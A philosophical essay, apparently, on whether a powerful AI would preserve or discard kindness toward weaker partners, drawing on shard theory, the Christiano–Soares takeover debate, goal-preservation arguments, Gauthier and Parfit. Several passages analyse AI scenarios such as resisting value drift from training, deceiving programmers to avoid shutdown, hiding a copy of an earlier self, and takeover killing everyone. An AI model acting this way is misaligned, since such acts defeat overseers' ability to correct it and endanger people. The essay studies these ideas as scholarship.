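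The robot also picks up other shards, for seeking power, getting reward, playing games and winning human approval. Once it understands its own training, it sees that further training could strengthen some of these at the expense of others. It therefore tries to keep its values from drifting. For example, it might limit how strongly each shard can act, or set up tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself if its values change too much. It must also guard against an "internal coup", in which some shards suddenly steer it towards a self-modification that favours them.

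Finally, the robot resolves the conflicts between its shards in what the essay calls a "values handshake". At first, it might pass up 100 distant diamonds because a nearby one has caught its attention, even though it could collect the distant ones and then come back to look at the nearby one. The robot can change its policy to get more of what each shard involved favours, and so it settles on a single consistent set of values.

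An agent could keep its kindness after a bargain of this kind. Suppose it now gives its partner 10 units when they meet, but ignores two chances to help from a distance, where it could give up 3 units each time to bring the partner 10. The agent would serve both its self-interest and its kindness better by skipping the gift and taking both distant chances. It would give up 6 units instead of 10, and the partner would receive 20 instead of 10. This change would remove an inconsistency by extending the agent's kindness to a partner it can't see.

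But only the shards active during the handshake can influence it. A kindness that operates only near people might have no influence if the agent rewrites itself alone. In the diamond story, the robot's wish for human approval is weak and active mainly near humans, because approval rarely caused its rewards, and the robot kills everyone before the handshake takes place. The story accepts this outcome because its aim is only to make diamonds, but it shows how little a minor shard can protect the people it concerns.

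The essay lists an open problem: how a shard becomes connected to the agent's picture of itself well enough to stop other shards from removing it. As next steps, it proposes developing a better theory of how values form and checking the inner workings of less advanced systems. This problem is close to Soares's worry. He objects that an agent's ability to see its shards doesn't determine what it will do with them, and that many of the robot's shards would have little to do with diamonds.

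### Whether a little kindness would be left

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes Soares and Yudkowsky's confidence that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill everyone. Leaving people alone would take only a tiny fraction of a vastly resourced AI's resources, so a very slight concern for weaker beings might be enough for it to spare them. He still accepts that an AI takeover would be terrible, and puts the chance that it would kill billions of people at about half.

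He uses "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and helping them get what they want. He thinks humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to this. He thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90 percent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. If the world produced $100 trillion a year, a millionth of that would be $100 million and a trillionth would be $100.

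Christiano argues that the messiness of a mind makes some kindness more likely. Human preferences on reflection are varied, both within a person and between people, and the less closely they are connected, the more chances there are for one of them to be kind. If an agent has *n* independent preferences and each has a probability *q* of being kind, the probability that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

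If *q* is 1 in 1,000, the probability is about 18 percent with 200 preferences and more than 99 percent with 5,000. If the outcomes for all the preferences are perfectly correlated, the probability stays at 1 in 1,000 however many there are.

Yudkowsky has listed many accidents of human history that may have made us kind, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to model one another. Christiano thinks such a list is evidence against kindness being rare, because if many separate factors can each produce some kindness, other minds will probably have factors of their own that do so. For example, AI systems learn to imitate humans, and their trainers reward them for being kind to people. He concedes that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers kept training it on tasks in which kindness was a serious handicap.

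The dispute also depends on what "a millionth" measures. Christiano uses it loosely for the share of resources an agent gives to helping others, the weight it puts on their interests, and the fraction of its parts that are kind. These can lead to very different behaviour. An agent with a *w* of one millionth gives up a unit only if its partner gains more than a million units, which may never happen. An agent that reserves a millionth of its 100 units for its partner gives 0.0001 units whatever the exchange rate. If reflection works like a bargain among many parts, a small kind part might keep a small share. If the agent combines everything into one score, that part might get nothing, unless the agent has so much that one more unit is worth almost nothing to it.

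Soares accepts that a trillionth of an AI's resources, spent on people's preferences in exactly the right way, could give people now alive a good future, but he doubts that an AI would spend it that way. An AI might grant people's wishes literally and let them ruin themselves, or it might care about some improved creature that it prefers to actual humans. He doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if we could help a young alien species, we would probably teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

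A related worry is that an AI might abandon the idea of a weak agent's preferences once it understood the world better. A farmer who once made offerings to a rain god stops when he learns how weather works, and he doesn't feel he has betrayed anyone. An AI might come to see our notion of what people want as similarly confused. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people, unlike the rain god, exist and could object. Christiano similarly argues that someone who tries to help others and finds that they hate it will normally try something else.

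Soares changed his mind a little during this exchange. He came to think there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI would keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred. He also said he had not really tried to quantify his confidence that people would end up dead, and was not sure he would go above 90 percent.

### How to tell whether a value is terminal

Soares and Yudkowsky themselves rely on the argument that agents protect their final goals. In the curiosity essay, an AI that wants only titanium cubes refuses to change itself to seek happiness, even though it foresees that it would be glad of the change. They don't expect an AI to protect kindness in the same way, because they doubt that it would want its partners to flourish for their own sake. They think its kindness would be a means to other goals, or a reaction confined to certain situations, and so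 would not affect what the AI decides to become.

Ordinary good behaviour can't show which kind of value an agent has, because Ben shares the catch whether he cares about Ann or only dreads guilt. His response to an offer to replace his conscience would be better evidence. Suppose the replacement is a device that keeps track of his debts and makes him just as trustworthy in Ann's eyes for as long as he needs her boat. If he only dreads guilt, he accepts, since he gets the same fish without the guilt. If he cares about Ann, he asks what will happen when he no longer needs the boat, and refuses when he learns that he will start to cheat her.

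The offer would have to be private, or Ben might refuse it just to protect his reputation. He should consider it both with Ann present and alone, and both as a question about her and as a general question about how to live. A concern that appears only in her presence might disappear if he edited himself elsewhere.

Asking an AI whether it wants to keep its values wouldn't be enough to establish that it would keep them. In the summer of 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it replied that it would like to remember past conversations better and understand emotion more deeply. They give this answer little weight because language models will also report being hungry, or having met someone on a holiday with an ex-wife. Researchers could get better evidence by finding the part of a system that represents other people's welfare and checking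 whether it affects the system's decisions about changing itself. If they disabled that part and the system then accepted changes it had previously refused, its concern for others would have been the reason it refused them.

Reflection may remove only part of an agent's concern for its partners. An agent that cares about them partly for their own sake and partly because cooperation is useful might replace most of that concern with calculation and keep the rest. The partners' future would then depend on how much concern was left.

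## The view that rationality leaves the choice open

An agent that deletes its concern for its partners works against something it wants at the time. Omohundro and Bostrom infer that a rational agent will normally refuse to do this. The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler reject that inference in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that an agent can drop any of its goals, including kindness, without being irrational in the sense the inference requires.

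They distinguish two kinds of rationality. Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to an end. A man who wants to be on time for a wedding but knowingly boards a train that will arrive too late fails in means-rationality. Ends-rationality is choosing one's ends based on reasons. A man who devotes his life to collecting bottle tops while his children go hungry may collect them very efficiently, but his choice of end still looks poor.

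Southan and colleagues limit their argument to means-rationality because Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold for almost any intelligent agent, whatever its goals. Gandhi believes that murder is wrong, which may give him a reason not to become a murderer, but a machine that makes paperclips need not have any such belief. It may also have no well-being, in which case changing its goals couldn't make it worse off.

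### The timing problem

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She paints all Monday, knowingly leaves the button alone, and spends Tuesday at the beach. The argument that she has not been irrational runs:

1. An agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
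2. On Monday, Marian has the goal and paints as much of the wall as she can.
3. On Tuesday, she no longer has the goal, so it doesn't require her to do anything.
4. So at no moment does she fail to take a required means to a goal she has.

The same steps apply to the agent with 100 units that cares about its partner. Suppose it deletes this concern on Monday and keeps all 100 units on Tuesday. Its partner has not yet lost anything when the agent deletes the concern, and by Tuesday the agent no longer cares whether its partner gets any units.

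Southan and colleagues accept that preserving a goal usually improves an agent's chances of achieving it, and so is usually rational. They deny only that means-rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They also don't predict that agents will drop their goals or would enjoy doing so. Their argument therefore differs from Everitt and colleagues' case of the hedonistic agent, which rewrites its utility function to get higher scores.

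### Is dropping a goal a bad means to it?

An obvious objection is that Marian is irrational on Monday, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall, and she knows she won't get one unless she presses it. Throwing her brushes into the river on Monday would have been irrational on Monday, even though the wall would have gone unpainted only on Tuesday. Letting the goal lapse has the same effect on the wall.

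Southan and colleagues agree about the brushes but make an exception for the goal itself. Without brushes, Marian would fail on Tuesday at something she still wanted to do, but if she gives up the goal, she leaves the wall unfinished without failing at any goal she has. They argue that giving up the goal can't have made her fail at it while she still had it, because the failure could only come afterwards.

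This answer ties irrationality too closely to failure. If a flood washes away Marian's brushes, she fails without having been irrational. If she throws them into the river and a neighbour happens to finish the wall, she gets what she wanted, but throwing them away was still foolish because of what she expected at the time. The same seems true of leaving the button alone.

Whether an agent loses anything by letting a goal lapse depends on exactly what it wants. Marian expects to lose something if she wants the wall to be blue by Wednesday, but she loses nothing if she only wants to avoid failing at goals she still has. Some ordinary goals are close to the second kind. Someone halfway through a crossword wants to finish it only for as long as it interests them, so they have no reason for regret if they get bored and stop wanting to.

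Caring about another person is usually more like wanting the wall to be blue. If Ben cares about Ann, he wants her to have enough to eat next month whether or not he still cares about her then. The timing problem therefore seems weakest for the kind of concern that would protect a partner. It is more convincing for a fondness that someone wants to act on only while it lasts.

An agent that judges changes by its present values will also keep such a concern even if philosophers decide that deleting it is permissible, because permission gives the agent no motive to delete it.

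The argument may also go wrong in moving from "irrational at no moment" to "not irrational". Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a would-be novelist might take every evening off for ten years and so never write the book, though no single evening off would have prevented it. If Tenenbaum is right, looking at Marian's Monday and Tuesday separately can't show that she wasn't irrational. But the novelist wanted to write the book throughout, whereas Marian stopped wanting to paint the wall, so the comparison doesn't settle whether she was irrational.

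### Can an agent have a goal without wanting to keep it?

Perhaps keeping a goal is part of having one. An employee who tells her boss that her goal is to finish a report, but doesn't mind whether she still wants to finish it after lunch, hardly seems to have that goal. On this view, Gandhi's refusal of the pill is part of caring about people's lives, so an agent that readily gave up its kindness never really had any.

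Southan and colleagues can reply that this assumes too much about what having a goal involves. Humans may be attached to their goals as well as guided by them, but a superintelligence might pursue an end for its own sake, and very skillfully, without being attached to it. A thesis about nearly all intelligent agents has to cover that kind of agent too.

Both sides can be right about different agents. Some agents judge whole futures by their present goals, and they will protect those goals even without a separate desire to do so. Others might act on whatever goal they have at each moment and be indifferent to what they will want next. A defender of Omohundro can still argue that developers are likely to build the first kind, since people are roughly like that and a machine that might stop pursuing its task would be hard to use. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a prediction about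 engineering and not on rationality alone.

### How often would a random agent keep its desires?

Bostrom says only that intelligent agents are likely to preserve their goals, which could be true even if rationality doesn't require it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine how likely goal preservation is. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He assigns each way the world could turn out a random number representing how well it would satisfy her. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.

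Sia first decides whether to keep or change her desires, then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires, she will choose *a*. Suppose she cares only about which prize she gets. Half the time she already prefers *a*, and the change makes no difference to her. The other half she prefers *b*, and she has to keep her desires to get it. She has no reason to change them in either case.

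Gallow then lets Sia care about the change itself, so that getting *a* with new desires could be worth more to her than getting either prize with her old ones. Changing her desires gets her one particular outcome, while keeping them gets her the better of two. The better of two random values usually beats a third, so she keeps her desires more than half the time. If all three values come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 2/3. With ten prizes, and new desires that would still lead her to one particular prize, it would be 10/11.

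Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires is more likely to keep them than to change them "in a great many decisions". He doesn't claim that this holds in most decisions, because he has no way to assign probabilities to the decisions the agent might face. The odds of keeping them may also be only slightly better than even. Still, he finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of means that suit almost any goal. He finds no similar tendency towards self-preservation or acquiring resources.

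He also gives a case in which keeping a goal would be a mistake. Sia wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. The left button changes her so that she wants only to push the right one, and the right button changes her back. With three turns, she can push left, right, left and score two by her original goal. If she starts with the right button to avoid being changed, she pushes right, left, right and scores one. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a less artificial case, in which a more powerful AI kidnaps a paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captive should adopt the new goal if it expects that doing so will lead to more paperclips than refusing.

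Gallow's results don't answer the timing problem, because his agent Sia judges every change by the desires she has beforehand, and Southan and colleagues say rationality doesn't require that. Random desires are also a poor model of an agent shaped by selection, since selection would probably have given it a desire for resources as well as concern for its partners. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, in discussing self-preservation, that something useful for one of an agent's goals may not be useful for its goals as a whole. Likewise, keeping its kindness helps an agent achieve its kind goals, but giving it up may better satisfy its desires as a whole.

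### Revising a goal for reasons

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) bases his argument on the choice of ends, a side of rationality that Southan and colleagues leave out. He thinks a general AI might well revise its final goal as it came to understand the world better. The opposing view, which he calls the finality argument, is that an agent could justify changing its final goal only by appeal to a higher goal, and by definition it has none.

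Totschnig regards two familiar objections to the finality argument as inconclusive. The first is that people change their deepest aims, as when a political activist gives up her cause to devote herself to her family. Supporters of the argument can reply that human minds are too messy to have had one final goal in the first place. The second is that never reconsidering a goal seems unintelligent. Supporters can reply that we shouldn't expect an artificial mind to share our sense of what is absurd.

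His own objection is that an agent's goals depend on its beliefs, both for what the goals mean and for whether the agent considers them valid. He illustrates the first point with Petersen's question about a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. Once it has used up all the paper and all the people, is a bent piece of wire that can never clip anything still a paperclip? The machine's answer affects what it will do. An agent that wants to treat its partners fairly would face a similar question when it became very strong. It may have learned what a partner is among equals who could all return a favour, and so never had to decide whether someone who can offer it nothing still counts.

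On the second point, Totschnig holds that goals get their authority from values, the higher standards an agent uses to judge its goals. He considers several ways a superintelligent AI might settle the question of its values. It might discover facts about what is right, or certain values might be part of being intelligent. It might also conclude that all values are arbitrary. An AI that discovered a duty to be fair might become fairer than its makers, while one that concluded that values are arbitrary might see no reason to keep its cooperative values.

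However, the finality argument can also be made about an agent's values. If an agent revises its goals to fit its values, those values seem to act as a final goal, and changing them would need its own justification. The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) describes such a hierarchy in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, her reply to Totschnig. A machine might make paperclips because its goal is to serve humanity, then make something else once people have enough of them. Dennis expects Totschnig to deny that this machine is fully autonomous, because its highest goal stays fixed. She doubts that the distinction matters much, since most people who watched the machine adopt and drop projects would call it autonomous.

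Where a cooperative value sits in the hierarchy matters a great deal. If Ben shares his catch equally because he cares about Ann, he might drop the rule of equal shares when he learns that she needs more than half, and his concern for her would be his reason. If that concern served a higher aim, such as having reliable access to a boat, he could drop the concern too.

Dennis rejects the finality argument on different grounds, arguing that real computer systems don't reason as it assumes. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state to reach, such as having enough paperclips, rather than a quantity to maximize. Systems with limited time may also accept the first option that is good enough, and cautious ones may prefer a safe option to one with a higher expected score. A system can even change its goals by accident, because no system has a perfect model of the world and it may not predict that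 an action will alter its utility function.

Some of these designs would make a cooperative value easier to lose. Suppose the agent with a *w* of 2 accepts any option worth at least 90% of the best one. Its best option, sharing, is worth 110, so it will accept anything worth at least 99, including deleting its concern and keeping all 100 units. An agent that wants its partner to have 10 units, and has already delivered them, might consider that goal finished. These examples show that an agent could deliberately drop a value it holds for its own sake, but Dennis doesn't estimate how often one would.

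### Neither choice is forbidden

If Southan and colleagues are right, means-rationality doesn't forbid a strong agent from deleting its concern for weaker partners. We couldn't rely on its intelligence to prevent this, because the agent could fully understand what it was doing and make no error in reasoning.

Means-rationality doesn't generally forbid keeping a cooperative value that uses up resources either. The agent that gives away 10 of its 100 units has used those 10 to get something it wants. It would be irrational only if it wanted the 10 units more than what it got for them, or turned down an offer that was better by its own standards. This half of the conclusion doesn't depend on the timing problem, because Omohundro and Bostrom also think an agent can rationally go on wanting almost anything. So no argument from means-rationality shows that a powerful agent must stop caring about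 others.

To predict what an agent will do, we would need to know whether it judges a change to itself by the values it has before the change, whether it wants its partners to do well even in a future where it has stopped caring about them, and whether it looks for the best option or stops at one that is good enough. Two equally intelligent agents could differ on all of these points because of how they were raised, trained or programmed, so one might refuse any offer to remove its kindness while the other quickly gave it up.

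## The view that an agent binds itself to cooperate and stays bound

Others have a reason not to help a weak agent become strong if they expect it to delete its kindness once it no longer needs them. The agent can foresee this, which gives it a reason to become something they can trust.

Suppose an agent cares only about its own resources and has 40 units. With its neighbours' help it could grow to 100, and they will help if they expect to get 10 units in return. Once it has the 100, nobody can make it hand over the 10. If it plans to keep everything and they realize this, they refuse and it stays at 40. If it changes itself so that it will hand over the 10, and they can see the change, they help and it ends with 90.

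The agent would do best by fooling its partners and keeping all 100 units. If they detect a false promise with probability *d*, it can expect 100(1 − *d*) + 40*d*, or 100 − 60*d*, from making one. That is less than the 90 it would get from a sincere promise whenever *d* is above one in six. If its partners wanted 30 units back, a sincere promise would be better only when *d* was above one in two. So the more an agent has to give up later, the better its partners must be at detecting false promises for sincerity to be the better choice.

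### The Foole and the knave

Thomas Hobbes discussed this problem in *Leviathan* (1651). His "Foole" accepts that it makes sense to enter agreements, but asks why he should keep one when he would gain by breaking it. Hobbes replies that people who band together for protection will not knowingly admit a man who reasons like this, and that he cannot survive alone. That is a good answer to someone who needs protection, but an agent that can defend itself has little to fear from exclusion.

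The "sensible knave" in David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) is more careful. He nearly always follows the rules and cheats only when he would gain a lot and do little damage to general trust. Hume thought that such people tend to overreach and get caught, and that they give up their peace of mind for trifles. But he admitted it would be hard to convince a man who felt no reluctance to cheat. A strong agent with good self-control might never overreach, and if it can edit itself, it need not feel uneasy either.

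### Gauthier's condition

According to MacIntosh (2022), philosophers before David Gauthier thought that an action was rational if it maximized the agent's expected utility, and that an intention was rational if it was an intention to perform such an action. Gauthier called an agent that reasons this way a straightforward maximizer. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared it with a constrained maximizer, which keeps its agreements with other constrained maximizers.

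If everyone can read everyone else's character, the constrained maximizer does at least as well as the straightforward maximizer, because it cooperates with its own kind and nobody can exploit it. Gauthier also considered what happens when people sometimes misread each other. In his model, exploiting a partner is worth 1, mutual cooperation *u''*, no cooperation *u'*, and being exploited 0, with *u''* greater than *u'*. Agents meet at random, and a share *r* of them are constrained maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a straightforward maximizer meets a constrained one, it exploits it with probability *q*. In all other cases, neither side cooperates.

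A constrained maximizer can then expect

r × [p × u'' + (1 − p) × u'] + (1 − r) × (1 − q) × u'

and a straightforward maximizer can expect

r × [q + (1 − q) × u'] + (1 − r) × u'

Both would get *u'* if nobody ever cooperated. Compared with that, the constrained maximizer gains *rp*(*u''* − *u'*) from its own kind and loses (1 − *r*)*qu'* to exploiters, while the straightforward maximizer gains *rq*(1 − *u'*). The cooperative disposition therefore pays when

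p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')]

The first term on the right compares what an agent can gain by exploiting a partner with what it can gain by cooperating. The second term reflects losses to exploiters and grows as cooperators become rarer.

If *u''* is 2/3, *u'* is 1/3 and half the population cooperates conditionally, the two terms are 2 and 1. The threshold is therefore 3, meaning cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognize each other as to be exploited. With the same payoffs, the threshold is 11 if only a tenth of the population cooperates and about 2.1 if nine tenths do. Frank's rare honest people do better because they can seek each other out, whereas these agents have to deal with whomever they meet.

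Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, finds a gap in the argument even when all agents know one another's dispositions. If two agents will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, both may wait, because neither has grounds for expecting the other to start. He discusses Richmond Campbell's suggestion that agents could instead look for partners who are ready to return cooperation when they move second. Ben has this trait if he shares the catch after Ann has lent him the boat. Mintoff also points out that Gauthier compares only the two dispositions he describes.

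Another difficulty is that the share *r* is not fixed if everyone chooses a disposition strategically, because it then depends on what the others choose. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor entering a population that follows simple rules. When two rational agents both choose their dispositions, they will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. The condition is therefore more useful for predicting how a newcomer would behave in an honest population than how two strategic agents would treat each other.

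### When the agent no longer needs trust

Gauthier's condition applies to agents that cannot force each other to cooperate. Mintoff makes this explicit for his own version of the problem, in which the two sides are too evenly matched for either to gain by coercion.

Suppose one agent grows until it does nearly as well alone as with a partner, so that *u'* rises towards *u''*. When half the population cooperates, the threshold simplifies to 1/(*u''* − *u'*). If *u''* stays at 2/3, the threshold rises from 3 to 15 when *u'* reaches 0.6, and to 60 when *u'* reaches 0.65. Once *u'* equals *u''*, the agent gains nothing from cooperation, so a disposition to cooperate can't benefit it, however well it recognizes honest partners.

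If the agent can also take what it wants by force, it gets the full payoff of 1 from everyone, including people who know its disposition. A cooperative disposition would bring it at most *u''*, which is less. The condition therefore gives a dominant agent no reason to acquire such a disposition, assuming it has no rivals left to reassure.

But the agent that grew from 40 units to 100 may have acquired the disposition earlier, when it needed trust and had good reason to become the kind of agent that pays. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, so the agent should still pay after it has become strong.

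### Parfit's objection

Derek Parfit rejected this step from rational dispositions to rational actions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. When the robber threatens the children, the man urges him to go ahead. No threat can influence him now, so the robber's best course is to leave. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

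Becoming an agent that pays its debts might likewise be wise, yet lead to an unwise payment later. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the agent's behaviour, because if the agent cannot remove its disposition to pay, the neighbours will receive their 10 units whether or not paying is rational. However, an agent that can edit itself could remove the disposition on the day the payment is due.

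MacIntosh (1991) argues in *Preference's Progress* that Gauthier's own reasoning implies the agent should remove its cooperative disposition once the partner has acted. Before then, the disposition is useful because it persuades the partner to cooperate. Afterwards, it only makes the agent pass up a gain. If the agent should always have whichever disposition serves it best, it should now switch to cheating. The partner can foresee this switch and so has no reason to cooperate.

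Gauthier could reply that the agent should adopt a disposition it cannot revoke. MacIntosh accepts that this would produce cooperation but denies that the cooperation would be rational. The principle that required the agent to adopt the disposition would now require the agent to drop it, and the agent would cooperate only because it had made the disposition irrevocable.

### Changing what the agent wants

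MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to change its preferences. An agent that wants only its own gain can see that others will cooperate with it only if it wants to cooperate with them, so it comes to want to cooperate. When cooperating later means giving up some gain, it cooperates because it now prefers to, without having to override any other wish.

This deals with the problem of the second switch. MacIntosh counts a set of preferences as rational to have if no other set would better satisfy those preferences. If the agent with 100 units has come to give its neighbours' units a weight *w* of 2, it would lose by deleting that concern. If it still wants all 100 for itself and has only added a rule that makes it give up units, it would gain 10 by deleting the rule. The two agents differ as the Ben who cares about Ann differs from the Ben who only dreads guilt.

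The agent still loses 10 units by its original standard when it pays. MacIntosh replies that the agent no longer has the preferences that would make it mind the loss.

Wanting mutual cooperation most does not always give an agent a reason to cooperate. MacIntosh gives an example in which two agents choose secretly, and each values mutual cooperation at 40, exploiting the other at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being exploited at 10. If each thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth (40 + 10)/2 = 25 and defecting is worth (30 + 20)/2 = 25, so neither has a reason to choose cooperation over defection.

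He therefore proposes more detailed preferences, which include wanting to cooperate with agents that have the same kind of preferences, but also a stronger preference for defecting against anyone who would cooperate unconditionally. This makes sense as a strategy, because an agent doesn't need to offer anything in return for help it would get anyway. But an agent that adopted only the concern it needed to win people's help could keep its word to neighbours who bargained hard while robbing a neighbour who helped it out of generosity.

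### The hitchhiker

Another answer to Parfit changes how the agent makes decisions but leaves its values alone. The usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A selfish traveller is stranded in the desert without cash. A driver who is good at reading faces will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. Once in town, he is safe whether he pays or not. If he is the sort of person who would then keep his money, the driver sees this and leaves him in the desert.

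The traveller cannot solve the problem by reasoning well once he is in town. Causal decision theory rates an action by its effects, and paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. Evidential decision theory also recommends keeping the money, because he already knows that he has been rescued and paying would give him no further evidence of it.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, an agent instead follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned where it was. Suppose survival is worth 100 to the traveller, paying reduces that to 90, and the driver judges the traveller's policy correctly with probability *a*. Paying is then worth 90*a* as a policy, and keeping the money is worth 100(1 − *a*). Paying is better whenever *a* is above about 0.53, so the driver's judgement has to be only slightly better than chance. An updateless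 traveller pays in town because he is still following the policy that got him there.

An agent of this kind could share its resources when strong without caring about its partners. It would have no reason to remove a cooperative value at that point, because it would not need such a value to keep its agreements. It would also not want to escape those agreements, since it would regard keeping them as the best policy.

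This binding protects only some of the agent's partners. The traveller benefits from a policy of paying the driver only because she decides whether to help by predicting what he will do. The policy gains him nothing if she would have rescued him anyway or could not tell whether he would pay. People who build a machine without being able to tell how it will treat them later are like a driver who cannot tell whether she will be paid, so the binding does not protect them.

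It also matters when the agent starts to reason like this. Suppose it follows causal decision theory until it is already strong, and then considers becoming updateless. Doing so can improve how future partners treat it, so it has a reason to honour the deals it makes from then on. It has no such reason to repay its old helpers, because it cannot influence the help it has already received.

### An AI that rewrites itself to be believed

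Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that uses something like MacIntosh's solution. It wants only to make paperclips, and its programmers are likely to turn it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but realizes that it would break this promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably know this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This is a good move by its original standard, because it expects to make more paperclips if it stays switched on.

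The agent later extends its concern to humanity as a whole and rewrites its code so that people can check its goals more easily. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It still keeps the bargain it made when it was weak, even though it no longer needs the programmers' trust.

The orthogonality thesis in the paper's title is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues think this fails in some environments, because a more intelligent agent would see more ways to benefit from changing its goals. They attribute most such changes to three conditions. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function and care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. They therefore expect that an AGI that quickly became the most powerful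 agent would probably leave its utility function alone. A bargain like the one in the story requires a period when the agent is clever enough to see the advantage of changing but still weak enough to need it.

If an agent can edit itself, reputation may work less well as a substitute for changing its values. A merchant may lose years of business if he cheats a customer, so customers have a reason to trust him. An AGI could cheat someone and then visibly rewrite itself to be honest in future. It would have less to lose by cheating, so a good reputation would give people less reason to trust it.

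Even after becoming dominant, the AGI in the story worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that would later switch it back to caring only about paperclips. By its old standard, it would have been better to deceive the programmers and keep its original goal, but such a mechanism would have been almost as good. It does not remember making one, but its earlier self could have tampered with its memory. It spends a lot of computing power searching for the mechanism and briefly considers destroying itself in case the mechanism exists.

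### When the commitment would hold

The commitment depends first on partners being able to inspect the agent before they give it the help that makes it strong. Their inspection can be imperfect. In the example with 40 units, a chance of just over one in six of detecting a false promise was enough to make sincerity the better choice. But partners must examine whatever will control the agent's decisions later, because a weak agent has a reason to behave well whether or not it has changed.

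The change must also be complete, so that the agent weighs the new concern both when it decides whether to pay and when it decides how to edit itself.

Even then, the agent might trade the concern away in a later bargain. Miller and colleagues imagine two AGIs, one that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To build trust, each changes itself to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both accept because they expect working with it to produce enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The thumbtack maker thus gives up its sincere concern for its partner's paperclips. A partner who wants lasting protection would need the agent to place a very high value on never making such a trade.

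Finally, there must be no way to restore the old agent. The agent might have hidden a copy of its earlier self on another machine, or written a program that will undo the change after ten years. Partners who inspected only the current agent would find that it really cared about them. The agent in the example would have done better, by its original standard, to hide a copy if its partners' chance of finding it before they helped was below one in six.

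After a complete change, the agent would want to find the copy as much as its partners do, because the copy threatens people it now cares about. It could help them search and tell them everything it remembers. But an agent that had never changed could pretend to help and lead them away from the right machine, and one that had changed might have erased its memory of where the copy was.

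## Whether learning that a value came from selection is a reason to drop it

An agent that changed itself to win its neighbours' help knows why it cares about them. Most agents learn where their values came from only later, if at all, as humans did from evolutionary biology. The discovery can be unsettling. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Kahane (2011) gives the example of someone who admires a beautiful person while knowing that this response evolved to pick out healthy, fertile mates. An agent might feel the same unease on learning that its fairness came from selection, and wonder whether to drop it. People who make evolutionary debunking arguments claim that such an origin is a reason to do so.

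### From an origin to a doubt

Applied to a cooperative value, the argument runs:

1. An agent believes that it ought to deal fairly with its partners, and selection explains why it believes this.
2. Selection favoured the belief because it helped those who held it to leave more copies, whether or not it was true.
3. So the agent is not justified in holding the belief.

Richard Joyce, who defends an argument of this kind in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), compares the situation to taking a pill. Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and then discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that produces this belief. The pill would have produced it even if Napoleon had won. So you should stop relying on the belief until you have looked it up, even though it happens to be true.

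The second premise is essential, because every belief has causes. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if that is right, anyone who wants to refute Marx has to find flaws in his reasons. A cause undermines a belief only when nothing connected with the truth also helped produce the belief, as when someone tosses a coin to decide what to believe.

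Selection also shaped our eyesight, but that doesn't make us distrust our eyes. Ancestors who failed to see a nearby lion were more likely to be killed, so we can't explain why good eyesight was useful without mentioning real lions. But Joyce thinks we can explain why moral beliefs were useful without mentioning any moral facts.

Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false. If Ben, who borrowed Ann's boat, loses his grounds for believing that he owes her half the catch, he doesn't thereby gain grounds for believing that he owes her nothing. Similarly, learning that a pill made you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo gives you no reason to think he won.

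It is harder for Ben to check whether equal shares are right than to check the date of a battle, which he can look up in a library. He might defend equal shares by appealing to fairness, and fairness by appealing to the idea that Ann matters as much as he does. Eventually he will reach something that simply seems right to him. If selection explains why it seems right, he has nothing further to check it against.

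### Street's dilemma

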